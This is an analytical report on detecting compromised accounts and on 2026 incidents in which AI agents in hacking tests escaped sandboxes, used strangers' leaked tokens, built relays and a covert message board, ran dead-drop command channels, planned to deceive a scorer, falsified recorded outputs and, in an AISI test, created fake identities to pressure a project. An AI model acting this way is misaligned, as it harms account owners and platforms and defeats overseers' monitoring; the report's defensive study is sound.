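For each group, let L be the total weight of the links inside it, K the sum of its members' link weights, and m the weight of all links, here 7. Modularity is the sum over all groups of

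L/m − (K/2m)².

With every account in its own group, the total is −0.34. Putting A and B together raises it to −0.16, and adding C raises it to 0. No further move raises it, so the program reports A, B and C as a community. D stays out despite its three addresses. E would stay out even without the first step, because no other account is linked to address 9.

On the real webmail data, with a minimum of ten addresses, only 1.7% of the flagged accounts were false positives. But this figure rests on a generous standard, since Stringhini and colleagues counted a whole community as malicious if at least 10% of its members were known spammers. The method also found only about 10% of the known spam accounts. Lowering the minimum to two addresses raised that share to 58%, but then 9.1% of the flagged accounts were false positives.

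EvilCohort flagged about 1.2 million webmail accounts over five months. The provider's filter had caught 59% of them sending at least one spam message on the day of detection. Stringhini and colleagues treat the other 502,159 as malicious accounts that the provider had missed. This is plausible because the accounts shared IP addresses, but it is harder to confirm.

Because the method ignores content, it can also run on logins alone, so in principle it could find accounts that a botnet uses for command and control but that never send spam. In eight days of logins to four social networks, it found 83 communities with 111,647 accounts. The researchers thought that four of these communities, with a total of 15 accounts, were probably false positives.

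### Stolen keys and tokens

Programs can often use a developer's account without anyone typing a password. They do this with an access key, which is a string of characters, or a token, which is a similar credential that usually expires sooner. Cloud services log the requests that programs make with these credentials. Customers of Amazon's cloud, AWS, can read this log, so both the account's owner and the platform can run a detector on it.

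In a 2026 post about the Hugging Face attack, the security company Elastic lists rules from its own product that look for stolen credentials. Four kinds matter most here:

| Sign in the log | Why a thief might cause it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived key appears from a new address | The thief works from a different machine | The owner adds a server |
| One token appears from several addresses | The owner and the thief both use it | A job runs on several machines |
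| A user or program asks for the first time which identity a credential belongs to | Whoever found the key may not know whose it is | A new script checks its settings |
| A burst of questions about permissions, or requests for stored secrets | The thief is finding out what the key can open | An administrator runs an audit |

One stolen key can be enough to trigger these signs, which is an advantage over COMPA's grouping step. Elastic gives no error rates, though, and disclaims complete coverage, so the list shows what a vendor thinks is worth watching for but not how well it works. The harmless causes are common, so whether the rules could be used alone would depend on their false-positive rate.

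Amazon and Microsoft have their own detectors that score activity against an account's history. According to *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection for Cloud Identity and Access* (2025), the detectors' closed design makes their results hard to interpret. In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, Nandan and Brautbar (2026) describe a model from the security vendor CrowdStrike that scores each event in an AWS log for an analyst to review. They evaluated only the events it flagged and say they can't estimate how many attacks it missed.

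*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of a detector against a simulated attacker who holds valid credentials and has watched the account for 72 hours. The detector caught 322 of 350 credential thefts (92.0%) and 235 of 280 attacks that imitated the owner's behaviour (83.9%). The lower rate for imitation would be expected from a detector that looks for unusual behaviour. It is unclear how well the detector would catch real intruders, since the researchers generated the attacks themselves.

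*Keys on Doormats* (2026) found about two million strings on public web pages that looked like credentials, and confirmed with the services that 1,748 of them worked. Nearly all the rest only resembled GitHub tokens, whose older format is easy to confuse with other web identifiers. Of the 1,515 possible AWS keys, 283 (19%) worked. Someone who finds a working key doesn't need to break in to get it, so the first trace of the theft may be the first time they use it. The models in the July 2026 attack also relied on exposed credentials.

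### Decoy credentials

A defender can also plant a decoy key that no legitimate program needs and wait for someone to try it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that an intruder in a cloud account may hold working credentials and know the cloud well, but has no legitimate reason to touch the decoy. The detector therefore doesn't need a model of the owner's habits.

The chance of success depends on how many real keys lie beside the decoys. If an intruder sees m real keys and k decoys, can't tell them apart and picks one at random, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the probability of detection as

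k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where β is the share of leaked decoys that the detector misses. With eight real keys, two decoys and a β of 5%, the probability is 19%. With eight decoys it is 47.5%.

An intruder who tries several keys is much more likely to trigger a decoy. If the intruder picks r different keys at random from m real keys and k decoys, the chance of triggering at least one decoy, ignoring missed alarms, is 1 − C(m, r) / C(m + k, r), where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r keys from m. With eight real keys and two decoys, trying five gives a probability of 78%. If AI agents test every credential they find, decoys should work especially well against them.

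This is a calculation rather than a field result, and it assumes that the decoys look real. A wrong length or checksum could give them away, so *Caught in the Act(ivation)* generates decoys from statistical models of each key format, but it does not prove that they are indistinguishable from real keys. Decoys also protect only the places where someone has planted them. Decoys on Hugging Face's own servers would not reveal an intruder's use of a third party's storage account unless the third party had planted some too.

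### An account borrowed once

These platform studies rely on repetition. Spammers who steal accounts want to reach many people, so they send the same text from hundreds of accounts or use the same infected machines to log in to all of them. An agent that needs somewhere to put a file may use one account for an hour. It has no audience to reach and no customer with a deadline, so the economic pressures that Cao and colleagues describe don't apply.

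The main results of all three systems are of little help against that second kind of theft. Egele and colleagues state that COMPA, with its grouping step, cannot detect a single malicious message from one compromised account. SynchroTrap looks for joint activity over a sustained period and drops small groups. EvilCohort needs several accounts that share addresses, so it missed account E. Even among the webmail provider's known spam accounts, 66,509 of about 170,000 had only one address that day. The provider usually suspended such accounts within a day of their first spam message, but a compromised storage account might never send spam.

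The individual profile does carry over. A platform has the IP address and browser for each login, data that Egele and colleagues lacked and thought would help. The results for company accounts suggest that a profile works best where behaviour is steady. It should therefore work well for a key that one backup program has used every night from one server, but poorly for a developer's personal account, which has new tools and projects every month. This is an inference from messages on Twitter, since none of the three studies tested file storage or relays.

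A platform can tolerate more false alarms if it responds gently. Facebook sent challenges, such as a puzzle or a text message, to accounts that SynchroTrap flagged, and most harmless users could presumably pass one. But between 5% and 15% of the flagged accounts, depending on the type of action, were flagged twice, in some cases because the attacker or the owner had cleared the challenge. Challenges are harder to use for access keys, because the legitimate user is often a program that can't answer a text message.

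### Legitimate agents as background traffic

All these detectors depend on knowing what normal behaviour looks like, and that changes when people let AI agents log in for them. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists ways in which browsing agents differ from people. Many run on automation software that leaves recognisable traces in the browser, and some fill in forms instantly. Their browsers also look more alike than those of human users. Zychlinski does not report how common these traits are, and platforms would once have treated several of them as signs of a bot.

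A popular agent service could cause errors in all three platform detectors. If it logs in to thousands of customers' accounts from one pool of cloud addresses, those accounts form the kind of community that EvilCohort reports. Stringhini and colleagues anticipated the same problem with Tor, which hides users' addresses behind a shared set of machines. Their follow-up check compares the number of browser types with the number of addresses. It might not help, because botnets often show the same browser at many addresses, and a fleet of identical agents would too. Agents that run a scheduled task every morning would also act at the same time, although SynchroTrap requires them to act on the same object. An account that a person shares with an agent has two sets of habits, much as The Guardian's account does.

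Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts connect an agent for the first time in one month, while attackers hijack 100 accounts. A first-use rule that flags every login from a new network would raise 10,000 alerts for the agents alone. Even if it caught every hijacked account and made no other mistakes, its precision would be about 1%.

The 1% is an assumption, and better figures are hard to find. Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that almost no telemetry on agent activity existed, which is one reason they want agents to carry identifiers. Without that telemetry, a platform can't tell how much of a rise in unusual logins comes from its customers' new tools.

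Platforms could exempt well-known agent services, much as COMPA exempts popular apps that post in bulk, but the exemption would also cover intruders who use those services. Elastic advises against trusting a whole tool for this reason, and recommends keeping alerts on for outcomes such as credential collection or a connection to an unusual destination, even when an approved agent is responsible. A platform that could reliably separate an agent's sessions from its owner's might also build a profile for each. The agent's profile might be more consistent than the owner's if its tasks are routine.

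## Investigations of agents that took over accounts without being told to

None of those platform studies recorded an AI agent taking over an account. The fullest record of agents doing so comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models used accounts that nobody had told them to use. OpenAI investigated with the agents' transcripts and its own network logs, while Hugging Face had its server logs and some files from a machine the agents had used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report a third investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI.

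The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to read a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated environments) without direct internet access. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their instructions allowed them to use only the flaw named in the task, so nobody had asked them to take over accounts.

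### Borrowed tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had used strangers' credentials two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 13 May 2026 needed a file that was missing from its task. It found a Hugging Face user's token exposed on the public internet and used the token to look for the file. The agent was allowed to browse the web through a filtered service, so it hadn't broken out of anything.

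On 26 May other agents used the same browsing service to go further. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and built a small relay system in about an hour (times in UTC):

- At 20:04 an agent wrote a file to a repository under one user's account. This is the earliest write to an outside platform that OpenAI has confirmed.
- At 20:15 an agent used the same token to request a new private dataset.
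- At 20:49 agents set up a web proxy, a program that fetches pages on someone else's behalf, on Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts small applications.
- At 20:54 they sent a Google search through the proxy, looking for a file they had failed to download earlier.
- At 21:08 they used the first proxy to set up a second one under a different user's account.

OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this episode to the July attack, and the agents belonged to an unrelated research workload, which suggests that the behaviour didn't depend on ExploitGym. It also didn't depend on a failure of network isolation, since OpenAI had given these agents a way to browse the web.

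### Accounts and services assembled in July

On 8 July the agents in the ExploitGym runs got past the network isolation around their sandboxes. Over the next five days they collected the following resources, which all belonged to other people or companies.

| Resource | How the agents obtained it | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's sandbox on Modal | Took over an application that was open to the internet | Base for the attack, relay |
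| An account at "Organization 1" | Found a credential in a public archive of leaked text | Staging and storage |
| Hugging Face user accounts | Found 14 tokens in a public dataset | Access to Hugging Face as existing users |
| Hugging Face datasets | Created new ones or reused existing ones | Commands, results and copied data |
| Paste, request-capture and screenshot sites | Used services open to anyone | Passing on requests and results |
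| Two accounts on other services | Found exposed credentials | Reading only |

A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a public application for another hacking benchmark, CyberGym. The agents first ran their own code in the customer's sandbox on 9 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes this sandbox as the base for the entire campaign. The agents used it to forward requests and query other services with exposed credentials. Modal has confirmed that its platform remained secure. MITRE would probably classify this step as Compromise Infrastructure, because the agents took over a running program rather than somebody's login.

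On 10 July Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. The relay also solved this problem, because requests sent through the sandbox would have appeared to come from Modal.

Organization 1 is OpenAI's name for a platform that stores software packages and similar files. On the evening of 9 July, agents found a credential for one user's account in an archive of Pastebin posts, and 45 minutes later they uploaded their first files. They stored attack tools, more credentials and responses from other services there until 13 July. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the misuse of this account.

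The four accounts that OpenAI listed in its 28 July update included one used as a relay and staging path and one used as a data store. These are presumably the Modal sandbox and the Organization 1 account, but OpenAI doesn't match the descriptions to those accounts. It also hasn't named the services where agents only read data.

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found the Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that the accounts had write access as well as read access, then posted the tokens for other agents to use. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, so the figures may refer to different times, but nobody has reconciled them.

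At least one agent considered an account's history when choosing which stolen token to use. To request access to a restricted dataset, it chose a token whose owner looked more established, because the request seemed more likely to succeed.

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents controlled the compromised servers through a public Hugging Face dataset instead of connecting to them directly. They installed a program that checked the dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to it. This dead drop was a complete C2 channel, so there was no separate server for a network operator to find. Hugging Face's servers were contacting Hugging Face's own platform. Agents also stored what they took in public datasets. One agent copied a 16-megabyte private archive into a public dataset in five encrypted parts.

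According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found that they had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to ExploitGym or CyberGym.

### A message board for agents

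The agents ran in separate sandboxes and had no approved way to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same package store, an internal copy of a product called Artifactory. Some noticed that they could create folders in it and began to write messages in the folder names.

On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible started the main board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

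Several agents contributed to getting into Hugging Face:

1. On the morning of 9 July the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and posted about needing credentials.
2. The next morning a second agent took up the search, found the tokens and posted them.
3. Early on 11 July the second agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files, including credentials. A third agent reproduced the method and shared it.
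4. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon a fourth agent ran the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then began assigning tasks to others.

OpenAI's chronology matches this sequence to within a few minutes at the main steps. The two chronologies are only partly independent, because Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI selected and supplied.

Some agents specialised in coordination. One had a much larger computing budget than the agent that started the board, and took over that agent's notes. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made about 10% of all assignments on the board when it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. It assigned some of the work for the Hugging Face attack but was not in charge of the attack.

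Agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They named an owner for a piece of work, posted HOLD to stop others from interfering, and invited vetoes before risky steps. These rules didn't always work. In one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. After another agent accidentally impersonated a peer, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published signing keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

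No person had asked for the accounts, but the agents asked one another for credentials in fairly readable text, so a monitor that read their messages would have found these requests. An agent can act on instructions even when no person gave them. In a group of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, 25 appeared to be following an assignment or division of labour from other agents.

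Very few agents held back. When one found email credentials in the Modal sandbox, it asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped it. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered reporting the hacking to a person. They found between three and six, none of which tried to report it.

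### What the agents were looking for

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face drew the same conclusion from its logs. Wijk and colleagues instead think that most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a secondary aim.

Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But after reading the paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They thought they needed to deceive the scorer, and hoped to learn how it worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI used no scorer of this kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

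Wijk and colleagues classified the reasons that the 100 agents gave in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
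| General exploration | 44 |
| Assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. The two aims overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could help with both. The first company explanations were therefore incomplete but had some basis. OpenAI's later technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

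These figures are less certain than they look because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classification, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check it in detail. The same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues say that no redaction affected their conclusions, except where they note it.

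The third row of the table is the most relevant to how agents acquire accounts. Two-thirds of these agents gave shared infrastructure or credentials as a reason, often alongside more specific aims. Many had no clear plan for using what they might find. One wrote that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". A detector that tries to infer an attacker's goal from the resources the attacker collects could easily be misled by agents that collect resources in case they prove useful.

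Impossible tasks also contributed. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI used, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Alerts and responses

OpenAI had several warnings before and after the attack. The table lists them in order, together with Hugging Face's detection.

| Date (2026) | Signal | What it exposed | Response |
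|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and unapproved internet access | Improvised communication and access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open services on many machines | Intrusion within OpenAI's research network | Staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed and monitoring raised an alert | Administrator-level intrusion into the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
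| By 13 July | Hugging Face's triage system connected several signals | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Intrusion within OpenAI's network | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials in a staging account | The outside account and the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

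The responders on 27 June traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a test of hacking skill is likely to produce port sweeps even when it goes as planned.

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that showed agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took the store offline, revoked credentials and reported the flaw to the manufacturer. But the incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although the June responders had already found one. The agents had a new board a day after testing resumed.

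In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames poor operational security more than advanced AI. Horatau points out that every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared component with network access, a mistake that security engineers have known about for decades. The June alert supports this view, because the detector worked and people let the activity continue. The argument explains the May episode less well, because those agents took over accounts while using web access that OpenAI had allowed.

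OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's public disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about requests for information on identities within OpenAI's network. These requests resemble some of the signs of stolen cloud credentials that Elastic lists. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

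These agents ran on a different model from the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the agents that collect credentials is therefore not enough if other agents can still find the credentials.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from the Organization 1 staging account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also come across the same account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Willison (2026) concludes, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI learned it was responsible from this exchange.

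In its 21 July statement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face's systems detected the attack on Hugging Face.

The automated alerts all concerned intrusions into the alerting company's own network. None showed that agents were collecting other people's accounts, and OpenAI's report mentions no warning from Modal, Organization 1 or the accounts' owners. Investigators identified the staging account more than ten days after its first use by analysing a file the agents had stored there.

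### Triage and reconstruction at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model reviews data from the company's security systems to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the connection between several signals exposed the attack. BotHunter also combined weak evidence, but with fixed weights instead of a model's judgement. Hugging Face hasn't published the triage system's false-positive rate or the time of its first alert, and one success doesn't show how often the system misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

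The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction was at 14:14 on Monday, 46 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend caused some delay.

The attack slowed partly because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time, around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some process outside the agents' control ended their runs. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

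While responding, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox. It first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing the real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The model helped sort about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters and decrypt most of the agents' hidden instructions. Hugging Face estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days.

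On 16 July Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but couldn't name the model. It suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without restrictions. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's own test. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's network name in its evidence by 20 July, but an attacker could have been using OpenAI's server as a relay, so identifying the model required OpenAI's records.

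Hugging Face's reconstruction covers only the actions the company could recover. It begins at 02:28 on 9 July, about six hours before the earliest time at which OpenAI confirms that agents were running their own code in the Modal sandbox, possibly because Hugging Face counted submissions to the benchmark application as well as commands. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's public replay of the attack, removes or generalises credentials, server names and indicators of compromise. This protects the people affected, but other companies can't use the replay to search their own logs for the same accounts and addresses.

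### Safeguards missing from the test

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers, or has added since, would have caught the attack. It bases this on four findings:

- The classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers.
- With the instructions and harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall to less than 1% of its earlier level.
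- A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript OpenAI tested.
- The current system for monitoring the models' chain of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The first finding doesn't help much with compromised accounts. Tasks in ExploitGym require exploits, so a classifier for hacking would also flag an agent that kept to its task. The second finding concerns prevention rather than detection. Reviewing individual actions is more relevant, because a reviewer can flag the use of a stranger's token. OpenAI calls this experiment preliminary and doesn't report the number of transcripts or how often the reviewer stopped harmless actions.

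The alert described in the fourth finding would have come more than a day before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal files, which happened at 04:38 on 11 July. It would therefore have preceded the discovery of the 14 tokens at 09:41 on 10 July, but it might not have preceded the takeover of the Organization 1 account on the evening of 9 July. OpenAI revised the monitoring system after the attack, when it already knew what the agents had done.

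An early alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the responders on 27 June did not. OpenAI has since begun requiring responders to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Reviewers and monitors also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified the recorded output of some actions. All the cases they found were small tests, and the steps that prepared the falsification remained visible. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two reports may refer to different logs, but as written they are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues didn't independently check the four findings because OpenAI's safeguards were outside their agreed scope, which also excluded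 the May episode and the events of 19 July.

### Fake accounts in a British government test

Later in July, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) created new accounts to influence a real person. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), identifies 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, created fake online identities to pressure the project. These attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which AISI published in October, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack.

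AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that it had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution. Impossible tasks preceded both this incident and the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike in that attack, the agents in AISI's test created new accounts, which have no past behaviour for a platform to compare with new activity.

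The institute's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to the statement reprinted in ISPR's *AI agents create fake identities and deceive humans* (2026). In OpenAI's case too, the first alarm came from the tester's own network. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this test and the other AI companies' incidents had different causes but "weren't being monitored". His criticism is too broad if it includes network monitoring, which raised alarms in both cases, but it is fairer if applied to the failure to monitor the agents' actions as they happened.

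## Forensic reports on how agent-run attacks differ from human-run ones

After the July attack, OpenAI could read its agents' transcripts, but most victims have only the traces on their own systems and sometimes a few files the attacker left exposed. Several security companies have tried to work out from such evidence whether an AI agent ran an attack, and their conclusions depend on what they think a human-run attack looks like.

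### What people and their scripts leave behind

People who attack by hand type slowly, mistype commands, and stop to read the results and to sleep. But most also run scripts, which can be as fast as an agent. Speed can therefore rule out a person typing, but it can't distinguish an agent from a script.

Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, asks in *AI agent at the wheel* whether somebody wrote the commands before the attack or a model composed them during it. In Clark's account, a prepared script leaves the same traces at every victim. It identifies itself to web servers in the same way, runs its commands in the same order, repeats the same typing error, and makes its next attempt whether or not the last one worked.

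Human teams are also expected to be slow between steps. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, writes in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) that a human team would normally spread the work seen in the July attack over weeks or months and lie dormant between phases. It reasons that reconnaissance takes patience, tools take time to build, and somebody has to decide on each escalation, but it gives no figures. Neither company reports measurements of working hours, pauses or typing errors across a set of human-run attacks, so the baseline for human attackers rests mostly on professional experience.

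Infrastructure is a firmer basis for comparison, although the people in the most recent cases used AI for part of the work. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS lists only two IP addresses for the campaign, and both were active throughout.

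Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, tracked another AI-assisted group that attacked a transport company and government bodies in Mexico. The group set up a server in February 2026, was using a different one by April, and still had that one in June. The operators of the BankPatch botnet had changed networks every few weeks. In all three cases, a known address stayed useful to defenders for weeks.

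### Sysdig's case of 10 May 2026

The attack that Sysdig recorded on 10 May began at an exposed marimo notebook, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser. The attacker found two cloud credentials there and used them to fetch an SSH key, a file that works as a login, from the victim's AWS account. The attacker then used the key to log in to a gateway server and copied an internal database from there.

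| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | Search for credentials begins |
| About 18:38 | Notebook session ends |
| 19:26:31 | First cloud request with a stolen credential |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the SSH key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the gateway |
| 19:32:23 | Last database request |

The later steps were fast. AWS received 12 requests for the stored key from 11 IP addresses in 22 seconds, and the attacker then ran eight sessions on the gateway from six addresses in 113 seconds. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs at many locations and can send each request from a different location.

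Clark points out that this rotation defeats a detector that counts requests per address. A detector that groups requests by credential should notice it easily, because one key used from 11 addresses within 22 seconds is an extreme case of a sign that Elastic's rules already cover. However, the rotation isn't evidence of an agent, because the service would also rotate addresses for a script or a person.

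Clark's figures for the attack's speed conflict. The whole attack took under an hour according to the summary, but almost 69 minutes according to the timeline. Clark also gives a four-minute gap between the search for credentials and the first cloud request, but that gap is 62 minutes in the timeline. Clark may have confused it with the gap between the first cloud request and the first gateway login, which was four minutes. Clark describes the gateway sessions as running one block of commands every ten seconds and, in the same paragraph, at "sub-second cadence". The five blocks with published times are 8 to 22 seconds apart.

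### Four reasons for inferring an agent

Clark has four reasons for thinking that a model composed the gateway commands as the attack went along.

The attacker seemed to guess what the database contained. Nothing on the gateway showed which application the database belonged to. The attacker first asked for a list of its tables, then eight seconds later for a table named "credential", and finally for six tables at once. The six names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but no released version of Langflow has a credential table. Clark concludes that a model was relying on general knowledge of such databases, since someone who had written and tested a script would know the real names.

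A script meant for many applications might also try a list of likely names and ignore the ones that don't exist. Clark doesn't say which tables were on the list the attacker retrieved. If "credential" was on it, the attacker was reading the name rather than guessing it, and eight seconds is short but not impossible for a person with a query ready.

One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese, which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." A finished script would not need such a remark. A person might write one, but Clark argues that they would not do so while running sessions from six addresses at sub-second speed. Two details weaken this argument: the published times show gaps of many seconds, and the proxy service would have changed the addresses without any effort by the person. Somebody could also have pasted in blocks that a chatbot had written, including the comments.

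The commands seemed designed for a program to read the results. They put markers between results, grouped several database requests together, limited some output to 30 or 40 lines, and turned off the feature that shows long results a page at a time. Clark thinks the limits kept the results from filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), whereas a script would normally save everything.

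Clark admits that a well-made script could have any one of these habits but considers them decisive in combination. But the habits aren't independent, because anyone who runs commands remotely and collects the output automatically has a reason to adopt most of them. Some details also don't fit the pattern. The last and largest database request had no limit on its output, and the database requests kept their error messages, although Clark writes that every command discarded them.

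Finally, the attacker used values from one result in the next step. The database password came from a file the attacker had just opened, and the name of the cloud secret came from a list that AWS had returned 20 seconds before the request. Clark concedes that a script could do this if its author had written code to extract the values, but finds it telling that the attacker used real values where they were easy to extract and guessed elsewhere. That mixture largely disappears if the table names weren't guesses.

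These signs make a fixed script unlikely. They are much weaker evidence against a person working with an AI assistant, reading each result and approving the next block. The 48-minute pause after the notebook session is consistent with that arrangement. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another during the pause, and a person may well have done this. The attack would then count as one that a person directed and a model partly carried out. This is compatible with Clark's conclusion, which covers only the steps after the first break-in.

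### Planted text and quick repairs

Sysdig's later cases provide better evidence because they show how the attacker reacted to something unexpected. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on another marimo notebook on 29 May. An error message contained planted text that pointed to another location on the server, and the attacker's software sent a request there. Clark argues that a person would skip such text and that only a program treating the whole reply as meaningful would act on it.

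This kind of test has an advantage over command style because the defender chooses the text and can ask for something that no ordinary script would do. A request to visit a location is not ideal, since a scanner that follows every link would visit it too. The attacker also sent a few harmless words through its delivery channel before sending real code. Clark reads this as typical of an autonomous harness, but careful human programmers also test their tools.

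*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an operator whose agent broke into a Langflow server and then destroyed databases on another machine for ransom. The agent created an administrator account, failed to log in to it, and sent a 15-line correction 31 seconds later. The new code deleted the account, replaced the step that had probably spoiled the password, and recreated the account. The next login worked. Other repairs were just as specific. For example, when a storage server replied in an unexpected format, the agent's next attempt read that format.

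A script with prepared fallbacks could react as fast, but only to failures its author had foreseen. A person could hardly diagnose the fault and write a fix unaided in half a minute. Quick, specific repair is therefore the strongest of Sysdig's signs of an agent, though a person who pasted the error into a chatbot and immediately ran the answer might come close to that speed.

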